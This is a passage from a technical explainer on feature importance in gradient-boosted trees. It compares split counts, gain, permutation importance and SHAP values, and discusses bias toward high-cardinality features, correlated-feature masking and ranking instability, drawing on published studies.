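| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

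Only the mean absolute SHAP value and permutation importance raise cough's score and leave fever's unchanged. In this example, both depend only on how much the output changes when a symptom flips. The mean absolute SHAP value is half the average change, and permutation importance is half the average squared change.

One weakness of the example as an argument against split counts in particular is that it depends on the idle splits. Lundberg and colleagues explain in a footnote that training kept these splits because their leaf values differed slightly before rounding. If we remove the idle splits from both models, every count is 1, so cough's count no longer falls, though it still doesn't rise. Cough's gain still falls, because idle splits contribute nothing to gain.

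The conclusion still holds, because a slightly different function gives the same result without idle splits. Its output is 80 when both symptoms are present, plus 20 for fever and 10 for cough. Fever has the larger gain at the top (900 against 625), so the tree splits on fever first and then needs a cough split on each side. If the 10 for cough is raised to 30, cough has the larger gain at the top (1,225 against 900), and its split count falls from 2 to 1.

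### Tests on people and on tweets

In the first of two experiments testing the measures, Lundberg and colleagues showed the Model A tree to 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned that a person with fever and cough had a risk of 80 instead of the usual 20, and divided the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. Equal shares, which match the SHAP values, were the most common answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, the first split, and fewer still gave more to cough. This is weak support for SHAP, since someone with no opinion would also choose equal shares.

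The second experiment is more informative about counts. It used an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth up to 30, trained on 11,712 tweets about airlines, each with a sentiment score from −1 to 1. The features were 1,686 words. In each of 2,928 test tweets, the feature with the most negative influence according to a measure had its value replaced with the value from a random training tweet. If the feature really was lowering the predicted score, the replacement should raise it.

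SHAP values produced the largest total rise, but the comparison favours SHAP because it can pick a different word for each tweet, while the global measures must use one word for all of them. Among the global measures, gain and permutation importance both picked "thank", whose absence makes a tweet look less positive. Split count picked "to", which is hard to defend as a guide to what drives sentiment. A common word like "to" can divide almost any group of tweets a little further, and trees up to 30 levels deep have many small groups to divide.

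### What counts have going for them

Counting splits takes almost no time, even for a huge model, while more reliable measures such as SHAP values take longer. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds to compute the SHAP values of one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10. At that speed, 100,000 predictions would take more than two hours.

A count is also exact, whereas permutation importance varies with the random shuffle. Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur, such as a freezing day with the warm wind of a heatwave. The model may behave oddly on those inputs because the training data contained nothing like them.

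Most importantly, counting splits requires no data. If a hospital shares a model but not its patient records, the recipient can still count the splits. Permutation importance requires labelled examples, and its value depends on which examples are used. For example, if nobody in the test set has a fever, cough's permutation importance in Model A is zero.

Split counts are also the right measure for some questions about a model's form. Someone who wants to shrink a model to fit on a small device, or to check its thresholds by hand, needs to know which features are used in the most splits. The counts mislead when people read them as a feature's effect on predictions.

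### What to assume about missing features

SHAP values are a common yardstick for the other measures, partly because of a uniqueness result. Lundberg and colleagues state that no other way of dividing up a prediction is consistent, adds up to the output and gives nothing to missing features. But the result takes $v(S)$ as given, and there are several ways to define the expected output when some features are unknown. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, list three:

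- The baseline approach fills in unknown features from one fixed reference example.
- The marginal approach fills them in from randomly chosen examples, ignoring any link to the known features.
- The conditional approach uses only values that fit the known features.

The choice of baseline affects the results even in the fever model. With a healthy person as the baseline, someone with both symptoms in Model B gets 40 for fever and 50 for cough, instead of 30 and 35.

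The conditional approach can credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the data for Model A also has a column for a high thermometer reading, which always matches fever and appears in no split. Learning the reading tells us whether the person has a fever, so it changes the expected output. For a person with both symptoms, the conditional approach gives cough 33.3 points, and fever and the reading 13.3 each. The marginal approach gives the reading zero, which matches its split count. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. Marginal values are better suited to explaining what a model computes.

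Like split counts, the "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for computing SHAP values for trees, needs only the saved model and no separate dataset. When it reaches a split on a feature treated as unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way, using counts stored in the tree. These weights depend on the tree's structure, so two models that make the same predictions can get different importances, as they can with split counts.

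In a group of 100 people, for example, 40 have both symptoms, 40 have neither, 10 have only fever and 10 have only cough. The original function gives 80 for someone with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain the prediction for someone with both. In the fever-first tree, the expected output given only the fever is 64, because 80% of people with a fever also have a cough. Given only the cough, it is 40, because the tree's first split is weighted by the half of the whole group who have a fever, even though 80% of people with a cough have one. Fever gets 36 points and cough gets 12. In the cough-first tree, these scores are swapped. The marginal and conditional approaches both give each symptom 24 points with either tree.

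Filom and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in two trees that compute the same function and fit the data almost equally well at each stage. The top-ranked feature differed between the trees for a non-negligible part of the data. They also show that the path-dependent values don't converge to either the marginal or the conditional values, however large the dataset. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example where a feature gets a positive value in one tree and a negative value in another tree with the same leaves.

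### Shapley or Banzhaf

Game theory offers other ways to share credit. The Banzhaf value averages the same differences, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, but gives every set $S$ equal weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{M-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The values no longer have to add up to the prediction. With only two features, the weights are the same as Shapley's, so the fever results don't change.

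Karczmarz and colleagues compared the two on four real datasets, with both boosted trees and single deep trees. They counted the swaps needed to turn one ranking of the ten most important features into the other. For boosted trees, the average was between 0.3 and 1.1 swaps on three datasets, and 3.1 on a flight-delay dataset with 647 columns. For single trees, with depth limits from 10 to 100, the average ranged from 1.7 to 6.8.

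They also prove that the mean absolute Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical when all features are independent, evenly balanced yes/no features and each one always pushes the output in the same direction. The fever models meet these conditions. The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf therefore matters much less than the treatment of missing features when ranking the features of an ordinary boosted model.

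Rounding errors are also a problem in deep trees. In an artificial tree deeper than about 50 levels, they made the computed Shapley values completely unreliable, while the Banzhaf values stayed accurate. Boosted trees are rarely that deep, but Karczmarz and colleagues saw different implementations of Shapley values disagree on the order of the top ten features even at depth 4.

### Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

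A more radical objection applies even to exact Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that if those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

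Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

```
feature 1?
  yes:  1
  no:   feature 2?   no: -0.5    yes: 1.5
```

Suppose both features are "yes", so that the output is 1. Feature 1 guarantees this by itself, which makes feature 2 irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 before either feature is known. Learning feature 1 first raises it by 0.25. Learning feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and learning feature 1 then lowers it by 0.25. The two changes from feature 1 cancel, so the only relevant feature gets a SHAP value of zero and the irrelevant one gets 0.25.

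*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such results to the use of expected values, which include parts of the input space that are irrelevant to the prediction. Here, all of feature 2's credit comes from cases where feature 1 is "no".

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, but this happens in only about 10% of the roughly one million combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature ranks first in 1.90% of the functions and 0.16% of the combinations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of yes/no features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the results to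 further families of models.

Huang and Marques-Silva also tested the SHAP software against exact Shapley values, using decision trees trained on six public datasets with yes/no features. The software reproduced the exact ranking in 113 of 3,200 cases (3.53%). Of those 113 matches, 50 came from a dataset with only 64 cases, and four datasets had no matches. These were single trees, so the result is weak evidence about TreeSHAP on a boosted ensemble, but it is a reason to check which algorithm produced any SHAP output before treating it as exact.

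Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that replace the expected output with a measure based on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. Whether ordinary SHAP values need correcting depends on what the user wants to know. Feature 2 raises the expected output when feature 1 is unknown, so 0.25 is a correct answer for someone who wants to know how features affect the expected output. It is a bad answer for someone who wants to know which feature could change this particular prediction.

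The objection is weaker against a ranking for the whole model. Over all four inputs, feature 2 has a permutation importance of 1 and feature 1 has 0.625, so ranking feature 2 first is reasonable. Each feature has one split, so split counts rank them equally.

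## Why features with many distinct values collect more splits

A feature unrelated to the outcome can still get splits, and it tends to get more if it has many distinct values. Statisticians call this selection bias because it comes from how training selects a feature for each split. Informative features with smooth effects also get many splits, but that is because they need many thresholds.

### The best of many accidents

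A yes/no feature has one possible threshold, while a numeric feature with 1,000 distinct values has 999. Suppose a feature is noise, and each of its thresholds has a 5% chance of looking good enough to get a split. With one threshold, the chance of a spurious split is 5%. With 20 independent thresholds, it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Real thresholds aren't independent, because moving a threshold to the next value sends only a few examples to the other side, so neighbouring thresholds tend to give similarly good or bad splits. If each side must keep at least a tenth of the examples, a numeric noise feature has about a 49% chance by a standard large-sample approximation, even with thousands of thresholds. That is lower than 64%, but still about ten times the chance for a yes/no feature.

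Boosting normally takes the split with the largest gain, however small, rather than applying a 5% test. If one noise feature is yes/no and another has 20 independent thresholds, each of the 21 candidate splits is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the feature with 20 thresholds is chosen about 95% of the time.

*Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* traces the bias in boosting to two causes. One is the gain formula, which squares averages of the residuals. Squaring turns chance errors in either direction into a positive amount:

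$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar{g}^2\right] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average over the $n$ examples in a node, $\mu$ is the true mean and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals. The expected gain from a randomly placed threshold on a noise feature is therefore $\sigma^2/2$ in the units of the heating example. The other cause is that training uses the same examples to find each feature's best threshold and to compare the features. Each feature is compared by its largest accidental gain, which is larger if the feature has more thresholds to try.

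Categories without a natural order make this bias much worse, because a split can put any group of them on one side. There are $2^{K-1}-1$ ways to divide $K$ categories in two: 7 for four categories, 511 for ten and more than half a million for twenty. Adler and Painsky (2021) explain in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* that training can instead sort the categories by their average outcome and scan only $K-1$ cut points. This saves time but doesn't remove the bias, because the scan still finds the best of all the groupings.

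Rough calculations for squared error, with no penalties and a large sample, show how much the type of feature matters:

| Noise feature | Typical gain of its best split |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.5σ² |
| Numeric | 2σ² |
| 10 unordered categories | 3σ² |
| 20 unordered categories | 6σ² |
| 50 unordered categories | 16σ² |
| 100 unordered categories | 32σ² |

For $K$ equally common categories, the gain is about $K\sigma^2/\pi$ when the best split puts the categories whose averages happen to be high on one side and the rest on the other. A numeric feature with thousands of values allows far less choice in how to group them, because a threshold can only separate lower values from higher ones. The extreme case is a row identifier treated as a category, such as the sample number in some breast cancer data. One split on it can separate the training outcomes better than any real feature could.

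How a category is encoded also affects its split counts, even when chance plays no part. In *A Comparison of Modeling Preprocessing Techniques* (2023), a study from a credit-risk consultancy, Johnson, Liu and colleagues encoded the same three-way category in two ways and trained XGBoost on each. With three yes/no columns, the split counts were 128, 134 and 127. With Helmert coding, which uses two columns, they were 262 and 127, and the predictions were identical. One Helmert column takes three values, so its two thresholds can each separate off a different category, and its count of 262 is exactly the sum of 128 and 134.

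Li and Melikechi (2026) prove a limiting version of the bias in *Just add noise*. If no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that any tree splits on a categorical feature even once goes to zero as the sample grows, as long as there is at least one numeric feature. The proof assumes trees of limited depth in which every split node holds at least a fixed fraction of the data. The result is about which feature is chosen for a split, so it applies to split counts as directly as to gain. In a boosted ensemble, it strictly covers only the first tree, because later trees fit residuals that earlier trees have changed.

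### Small gains, full counts

Accidental splits usually have little gain, but each adds as much to the split count as any other split, like the last wind split in the heating example. A real yes/no feature whose effect is 0.2σ, with half of the examples on each side, has a gain of about $0.005\,n\sigma^2$ in a node with $n$ examples. At the top of a tree with 10,000 examples, that is 50σ², or 25 times the typical best gain of a numeric noise feature. In a node with 400 examples, the real gain is only 2σ², about the same as the accidental gain, which hardly depends on the size of the node. Noise features can therefore be chosen over real ones in the small nodes near the bottom of the trees, where most of the splits are.

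Late trees have the same problem. With stumps and shrinkage of 0.1, the gain from another split on the real feature falls from 50σ² to less than 2σ² after 16 splits on it. Those 16 splits have a total gain of about 254σ². A single later split on the noise feature typically has less than 1% of that total gain, but gives the noise feature a sixteenth of the real feature's split count.

Li and Melikechi give an example in which the outcome is the sum of a numeric feature, a yes/no feature and noise, each with a variance of 1. A single tree grows until every leaf is pure. It can use the yes/no feature only once, at the top, so all of the gain from fitting the noise goes to the numeric feature. They show that the shares of gain approach 2/3 for the numeric feature and 1/3 for the yes/no feature, although the two features matter equally.

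They don't calculate split counts, but the counts follow from the same argument. With 1,000 examples, the tree has 999 splits, and one of them uses the yes/no feature. That feature therefore gets 0.1% of the splits but about 33% of the gain. The difference would be smaller in a boosted ensemble, because boosted trees are much shallower and each new tree can use the yes/no feature again.

### Experiments with noise features

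The best-known experiment measured split counts in random forests. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) generated datasets of 120 examples with one numeric feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one setting, none of the features was related to the yes/no outcome, yet features with more categories had clearly higher average split counts over 1,000 runs.

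Gain did even worse than counts in this test, probably because features with many categories get more splits and also have a larger accidental gain per split, so the two errors multiply. The data also had no real effect to produce large gains that would outweigh the accidental ones.

In another setting, the two-category feature was informative, with a "yes" outcome 30% of the time in one category and 70% in the other. Neither split counts nor gain identified it as informative. The feature explained only 16% of the variance in the outcome, and the unpruned trees fitted much of the remaining variance with splits on chance patterns. Gain is therefore safer than split counts only if most of the gain comes from real effects.

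Permutation importance was right on average but unreliable in single runs, because its values varied more for features with more categories. It ranked the informative feature first in 93% of runs with this effect, but in 19% of runs with the weakest effect tested (45% against 55%), which is about the rate expected from guessing among five features.

Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, also used random forests but measured only gain. Their hardest test had 1,000 examples and ten features, and only one feature, a yes/no feature, was informative. In the regression version, its average rank over 100 repetitions was 3.71 with trees of depth 3 and 10.00 with trees of depth 10, so it came last every time in the deeper trees. They attribute this to splits on noise features being more likely deep in a tree. Ranking by split count would very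 likely give a similar result, because a path can split on a yes/no feature only once, which leaves only noise features for the levels below.

The same happens with real data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The random column ranked third out of 14 features by gain.

Adler and Painsky tested boosting with 6,000 examples, 100 trees of depth 3 and shrinkage of 0.1. The data had one numeric feature and four categorical ones, with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. They call split counts extremely biased, citing Strobl and colleagues, but they report results only for gain, permutation importance and SHAP values. When all five features were noise, the two with the most categories together had almost 90% of the gain in both LightGBM and a standard gradient boosting implementation. The numeric feature had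 little of the gain, although it had up to 6,000 distinct values. This fits the rough calculations above.

When the ten-category feature was informative, with outcome rates of 70% for half of its categories and 30% for the other half, it had these shares of the total gain:

| Method | Gain share of the only informative feature |
|---|---|
| Standard gradient boosting | 37% |
| LightGBM | 42% |
| CatBoost | 91% |
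| Cross-validated feature selection | 99.5% |

CatBoost, another boosting library, replaces each category with a number based on the outcomes of other examples in that category, so it can't regroup the categories freely at every node. In LightGBM and standard boosting, the informative feature's share of splits was probably even lower than its share of gain, because splits on the only informative feature should have more gain than the average split.

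SHAP values don't solve the problem, because the model does use the noise features. In LightGBM, the informative feature had only 55% of the total importance by SHAP value. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (October 2026) proposes a pessimistic SHAP score that reduces the importance of uninformative features with many values, but doesn't claim to remove the whole bias.

*Unbiased Gradient Boosting* gives a simpler example, which also measures gain. The data had a yes/no feature with an effect of 0.1σ, a six-category noise feature and a numeric noise feature. Over 1,000 repetitions, both noise features tended to have more gain than the informative feature.

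Johnson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about split counts in boosted trees. They used several measures to choose features for XGBoost models, on three artificial datasets and one dataset of real loans. Split count was the third most likely measure to select known noise features, and the resulting models were less accurate than those based on gain. They conclude that XGBoost often split on noise without improving its predictions. They report these results mainly in charts, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

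### Correcting the scores or the splits

Some remedies only rescore the splits of a finished model. Zhou and Hooker recalculate each split's gain using examples the tree didn't train on, which gives a noise feature an expected score of zero. In their ten-feature test, this improved the informative feature's average rank in deep trees from 10.00 to 1.55. For boosting, *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* replaces the squared sum of residuals in the gain formula with a product of two sums, one from the training data and one from held-out data. Chance errors in the two sums are independent, so they cancel on average.

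*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a fast correction for gain in random forests. None of these methods changes a split count, because the accidental splits remain in the trees.

Correcting the counts requires changing how splits are chosen. The boosting method UnbiasedGBM, from the same paper as the corrected gain, divides the training data into three equal parts. It uses one part to find each feature's best threshold, another to choose between the features, and the last to estimate the gain of the chosen split. If that estimate isn't above zero, the node stays a leaf. After tuning, UnbiasedGBM had the best average rank for accuracy on 60 datasets (1.72, against 2.43 for CatBoost, 2.85 for LightGBM and 3.00 for XGBoost). Most of the improvement came from choosing the feature with different data from that used to choose the threshold.

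One of these datasets, on how chemicals build up in living organisms, has a feature with 224 categories. Removing that feature raised LightGBM's score from 0.779 to 0.787, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. UnbiasedGBM scored 0.809 with the feature and 0.811 without it.

Adler and Painsky use cross-validation instead. At each node, they divide the examples into five parts, find each feature's best split on four of them and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for every part and choose the feature with the best average result. They then set its threshold using all the examples in the node. If no feature does better on the held-out examples than not splitting, they leave the node unsplit.

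When all five features were noise, this method gave every feature a gain of exactly zero. Adler and Painsky explain that the trees had no splits, so every split count was also zero. The method was about as accurate as the standard libraries on most of ten real datasets but less accurate on some. On bike rentals, for example, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.238 for LightGBM.

Strobl and colleagues recommend forests that first choose the feature with a statistical test of association, which accounts for the number of categories, and then look for a threshold. Even then, noise features had equal split counts only when each tree trained on a sample drawn without replacement. Sampling with replacement duplicates examples, which exaggerates accidental patterns, more so for features with more categories. Boosting usually samples rows without replacement, if it samples them at all, so this extra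 bias is mostly a problem for random forests.

*Just add noise* proposes adding a tiny random number to every value of each categorical feature, so that all features have equally many thresholds. In simulations with 200 examples, this raised the probability that a random forest's gain ranks an informative feature above an uninformative one from 0.80 to 0.94, but it had little effect on XGBoost's rankings. With split counts, the altered yes/no features can also get accidental splits, so the method spreads the inflation evenly across features instead of removing it.

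### Comparing counts with shuffled labels

Another approach leaves training unchanged and estimates how many splits each feature would get by chance. An analyst shuffles the outcomes among the examples, trains a new model and counts its splits. The features keep their values and their relationships with each other, but none of them can predict the shuffled outcomes. Repeating this many times gives a baseline for each feature. Unlike permutation importance, this method requires training a new model for every shuffle.

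This procedure is best developed for BART, the Bayesian relative of boosting. *BART* (2008) recommends using few trees to rank features, and supports this with a test on artificial data in which only five of ten features mattered. As the number of trees fell from 200 to 10, the splits became concentrated on those five. But a ranking doesn't show how large a feature's share of the splits has to be before it is meaningful.

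An equal share of the splits is a poor cutoff for telling useful features from noise. Bleich, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Variable selection for BART*, trained BART on 250 examples with 40 noise features. An equal share would have been 2.5% of the splits, but some features had much more and others much less. To find out why, they generated 100 such datasets and trained BART 50 times on each. A feature's share varied much more between datasets than between runs on the same data. The model was therefore fitting accidental patterns in each dataset, which retraining on the same data would not have revealed.

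Bleich and colleagues compare the real shares with those from shuffled outcomes, using one of three cutoffs:

- The local cutoff is the 95th percentile of the feature's own shuffled shares.
- The global maximum cutoff takes the largest share of any feature in each shuffle, and uses the 95th percentile of those.
- The global standard-error cutoff is the feature's mean shuffled share plus a number of standard deviations, which is the same for all features.

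The choice of cutoff makes a big difference. Bleich and colleagues looked for regulators of one yeast gene among about 40 proteins, using about 300 measurements. Four proteins passed the local cutoff, two passed the standard-error cutoff and one passed the global maximum. With 40 irrelevant features, about two would pass the local cutoff by chance, so that cutoff is best suited to listing candidates for further checks. The procedure resembles a significance test, but they say they don't attach a formal hypothesis test to it. The R package described in *bartMachine* (2013) includes all three cutoffs.

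Shuffling the outcomes can also miss real effects. *Variable Selection Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* describes a case with 500 examples, ten yes/no features and ten numeric ones. Two of the yes/no features had real effects of 10 and 5, with noise of standard deviation 1, but neither passed the local cutoff. Both got more splits with the real outcomes than with the shuffled ones, but so did the informative numeric features, so the two yes/no features' shares of the total hardly rose.

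Calculating shares separately for yes/no and numeric features solved this, and both effects then passed. The fix fails if a type has only one feature, because that feature's share of its type is always 100%. It also doesn't reduce the computation required. The example needed 100 models with shuffled outcomes and 10 with the real ones.

The same procedure should work for boosting, where giving each feature its own baseline matters even more. With shuffled outcomes, BART splits on yes/no and numeric features about equally often, because it doesn't search all features for the best threshold. Boosting does, so a 100-category feature may need a far higher count than a yes/no feature to stand out from its baseline. Every run also has to use the same number of trees. If training stops when held-out error no longer improves, a model with shuffled outcomes will stop almost immediately, and its low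 counts will make every feature in the real model look important.

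## How correlated features divide the splits

A feature can also have a low split count because the trees split on another feature instead. When two features carry the same information, training needs only one of them, and small details determine which one it uses.

### Two identical columns

Suppose the heating company stores the outdoor temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Like the number of bedrooms and its square in the Dakar rent model, the two columns always tie as candidates for a split. If the software breaks ties by choosing the first column, and Celsius comes first, Celsius gets all four temperature splits and Fahrenheit gets none. Reversing the column order would give all four splits to Fahrenheit without changing the forecasts.

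Random column sampling gives each tree only some of the features, so Fahrenheit can get splits in trees that don't have Celsius. If each tree gets each column with probability $q$ and ties still go to Celsius, Fahrenheit gets splits only in those trees, and its expected share of the pair's splits is about $(1-q)/(2-q)$. That is 17% if trees get 80% of the columns, 33% if they get half and 47% if they get a tenth. The division is close to even only if each tree gets a small fraction of the columns or the software breaks ties at random.

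An even division can be just as misleading. If the first two heating trees can split only on the Celsius column and the third only on the Fahrenheit column, each column has two splits. Wind, with three, now ranks first, although no forecast has changed. By total gain, Celsius still ranks first with 2,000, ahead of wind with 369, but Fahrenheit has only 132 because its splits come late.

A feature that loses its splits to another can disappear from the ranking. This is called masking. *Interpreting Complex Regression Models* (2018) describes a boosted model whose importance report ranked features by number of appearances. The report didn't list the number of days a user was active, although a separate analysis found that this feature picked out one of the most significant segments of the data. Some other feature was probably slightly more informative at every split.

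### Features that partly overlap

Most correlated features are only partly redundant. A split on one of them fits some of the signal they share, which leaves less for the others to explain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that whichever feature happens to be chosen first keeps an advantage in later trees, so importance builds up on it.

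Their worked example doesn't show this. Only feature A affects the outcome in the example, and feature B has correlation $r$ with A. Boosting with straight lines picks A first, and A's gain in the next step is $1/r^2$ times B's, or 1.23 times at a correlation of 0.9. But the ratio was already $1/r^2$ before the first step, so A still has the larger gain because it affects the outcome, not because it was picked first.

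Two features that matter equally make a better test. Let the outcome be the average of A and B plus noise, with both features scaled to a variance of 1. Each feature's gain depends on its covariance with the residuals, which starts at $(1+r)/2$ for both. After one step on A with shrinkage $\eta$, the covariances are

$$\text{A: } (1-\eta)\,\frac{1+r}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-\eta r)\,\frac{1+r}{2}$$

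With a correlation of 0.9 and shrinkage of 0.1, the step on A leaves a signal of 0.855 for A and 0.865 for B. It removes signal from both features but more from A, so the next step picks B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting alternates between the two features, so neither builds up a lead.

They attribute the build-up in real models to three things that straight lines lack: splits at thresholds, trees with several levels, and column sampling, which lets one feature gain more splits by chance. This explanation is plausible, but only experiments can show whether the build-up happens and how large it is.

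### The assumed ratio and the measured one

In their paper on the limits of feature rankings, Caraker and colleagues give formulas for the split counts. For an ensemble of $T$ trees, they assume that the first-chosen feature and any other feature in its correlated group have

$$n_{\text{first}} = \frac{T}{2-r^2}, \qquad n_{\text{other}} = \frac{(1-r^2)\,T}{2-r^2}$$

splits. The ratio between them is $1/(1-r^2)$. With 100 trees, two features and a correlation of 0.9, the counts are 84 and 16, a ratio of about 5.3.

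These formulas are axioms, assumed without proof. The argument for them is that once the first feature has explained what it can, only a fraction $1-r^2$ of the other's variance remains, so the trees divide between the two features in proportion to 1 and $1-r^2$. But greedy training always takes the larger gain instead of dividing the trees in proportion, and it also uses up the first feature's own signal. The formulas also can't hold literally for larger groups of features. For five features with a correlation of 0.9, they give a total of 148 splits in 100 stumps, which contain only 100 splits.

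Caraker and colleagues also measured the ratio. They trained XGBoost models of 100 trees without shrinkage on 2,000 examples, with ten features in two correlated groups of five, and repeated this with 30 seeds:

| Tree depth | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stumps) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
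| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

In stumps, the first-chosen feature has about twice as many splits as its partners at a correlation of 0.9, not five times as many. The corrected ratio is $1/(1-\alpha r^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of a feature's signal that one split captures. For stumps, $\alpha$ should be the 0.64 from earlier, and the best fit is 0.60. With $\alpha = 0.60$, the formula gives 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, which is close to the measured ratio. At a correlation of 0.3 it gives 1.06, but the measured ratio was 1.28.

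The correction doesn't work well for deeper trees. At depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. At depth 10 it is above 2 even for weakly correlated features, and Caraker and colleagues give no fitted value. Something other than correlation must account for most of the imbalance at that depth.

A further axiom, proportionality, is that a feature's importance in a given model equals a constant times its split count. This axiom is needed only to extend the ratio from split counts to scores such as SHAP values. In their own test, described earlier, the SHAP value per split varied between features, more so in deeper trees than in stumps. They accept proportionality as roughly right for stumps, consider it moderately violated in deeper trees, and describe the ratio as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

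### Very large models

Caraker and colleagues tested first-mover bias on 5,000 simulated examples with 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, so features within a group mattered equally. They repeated each test 50 times with new data, ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value rather than split count, and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the rankings.

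They compared a standard tuned model and one very large model with two ways of averaging SHAP values across models. The simpler way averages over 30 models that differ only in their random seed. The other, their own method DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings and heavy column sampling, discards the inaccurate ones and averages over a diverse selection of about 12.

| Method | Stability, r = 0 | Stability, r = 0.9 | Stability, r = 0.95 | Prediction error, r = 0.9 |
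|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| One model, about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.733 |
| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

The very large model was the least stable, which the paper presents as evidence that a long sequence of trees amplifies the first feature's advantage. But it was also the least stable when the features were uncorrelated and shared no signal. It trailed the tuned model in stability by 0.025 at a correlation of 0.95 and by 0.017 at zero. It also predicted worse, so some of the instability probably comes from poor fitting.

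In a second, more direct test, with features correlated at 0.9, the top feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily as a single model got more trees. The share stayed flat when averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees. The rise is good evidence that importance becomes more concentrated during training. The flat average is weaker evidence about the cause, because averaging would even out any concentration that falls on a different feature in each model.

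### Faithful, stable and complete

If chance decides which feature gets ahead, two equally good models can rank the same features differently. Caraker and colleagues show that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance score does.
- It is stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
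- It is complete: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

To prove this, suppose one model scores feature A above feature B and another scores B above A. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say A. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. The proof applies to any importance score, including the split count.

The proof does not use the split-count formulas or proportionality, but the ratio for SHAP values depends on both. The claim that averaging gives interchangeable features exactly equal scores also requires the constant of proportionality to be the same in every model. Lean, a proof-checking language, has verified the deductions, but the axioms are claims about boosted trees that only measurements can test.

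The core result follows almost directly from its assumption that some models rank one feature higher and others rank the other higher. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that a fixed ranking trivially cannot agree with conflicting models. They justify the assumption by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the importances reversed. That argument requires the features to matter equally, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee.

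Across 50 XGBoost models trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" (correlation 0.98) had nearly equal SHAP importance and changed order 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" (correlation 0.82) differed more in importance and changed order 2% of the time. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 and never changed order, because age was about three times as important.

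It is less clear how different two effects must be to prevent reversals. Caraker and colleagues report 48% reversals in one table and none in another, both at a correlation of 0.9 and with effects of 1.1 and 0.9.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that changed order in more than 10% of retrained models. The typical pair is more stable than this suggests, because a dataset with many features has many chances to contain one unstable pair. In the breast cancer data, 162 of 435 pairs were unstable when each model had a different training and test set, and 102 were unstable when both sets were fixed.

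Without row or column sampling, all 50 XGBoost models were identical whatever the seed. A reproducible ranking may therefore only mean that training had no randomness. When the seed was fixed and each model was trained on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable.

### Screening a single model

Retraining a model many times is expensive, so Caraker and colleagues propose a screen that needs only one. For each feature, it takes the proportion of trees that use the feature at all, $\hat p_j$. For features $j$ and $k$ it then computes

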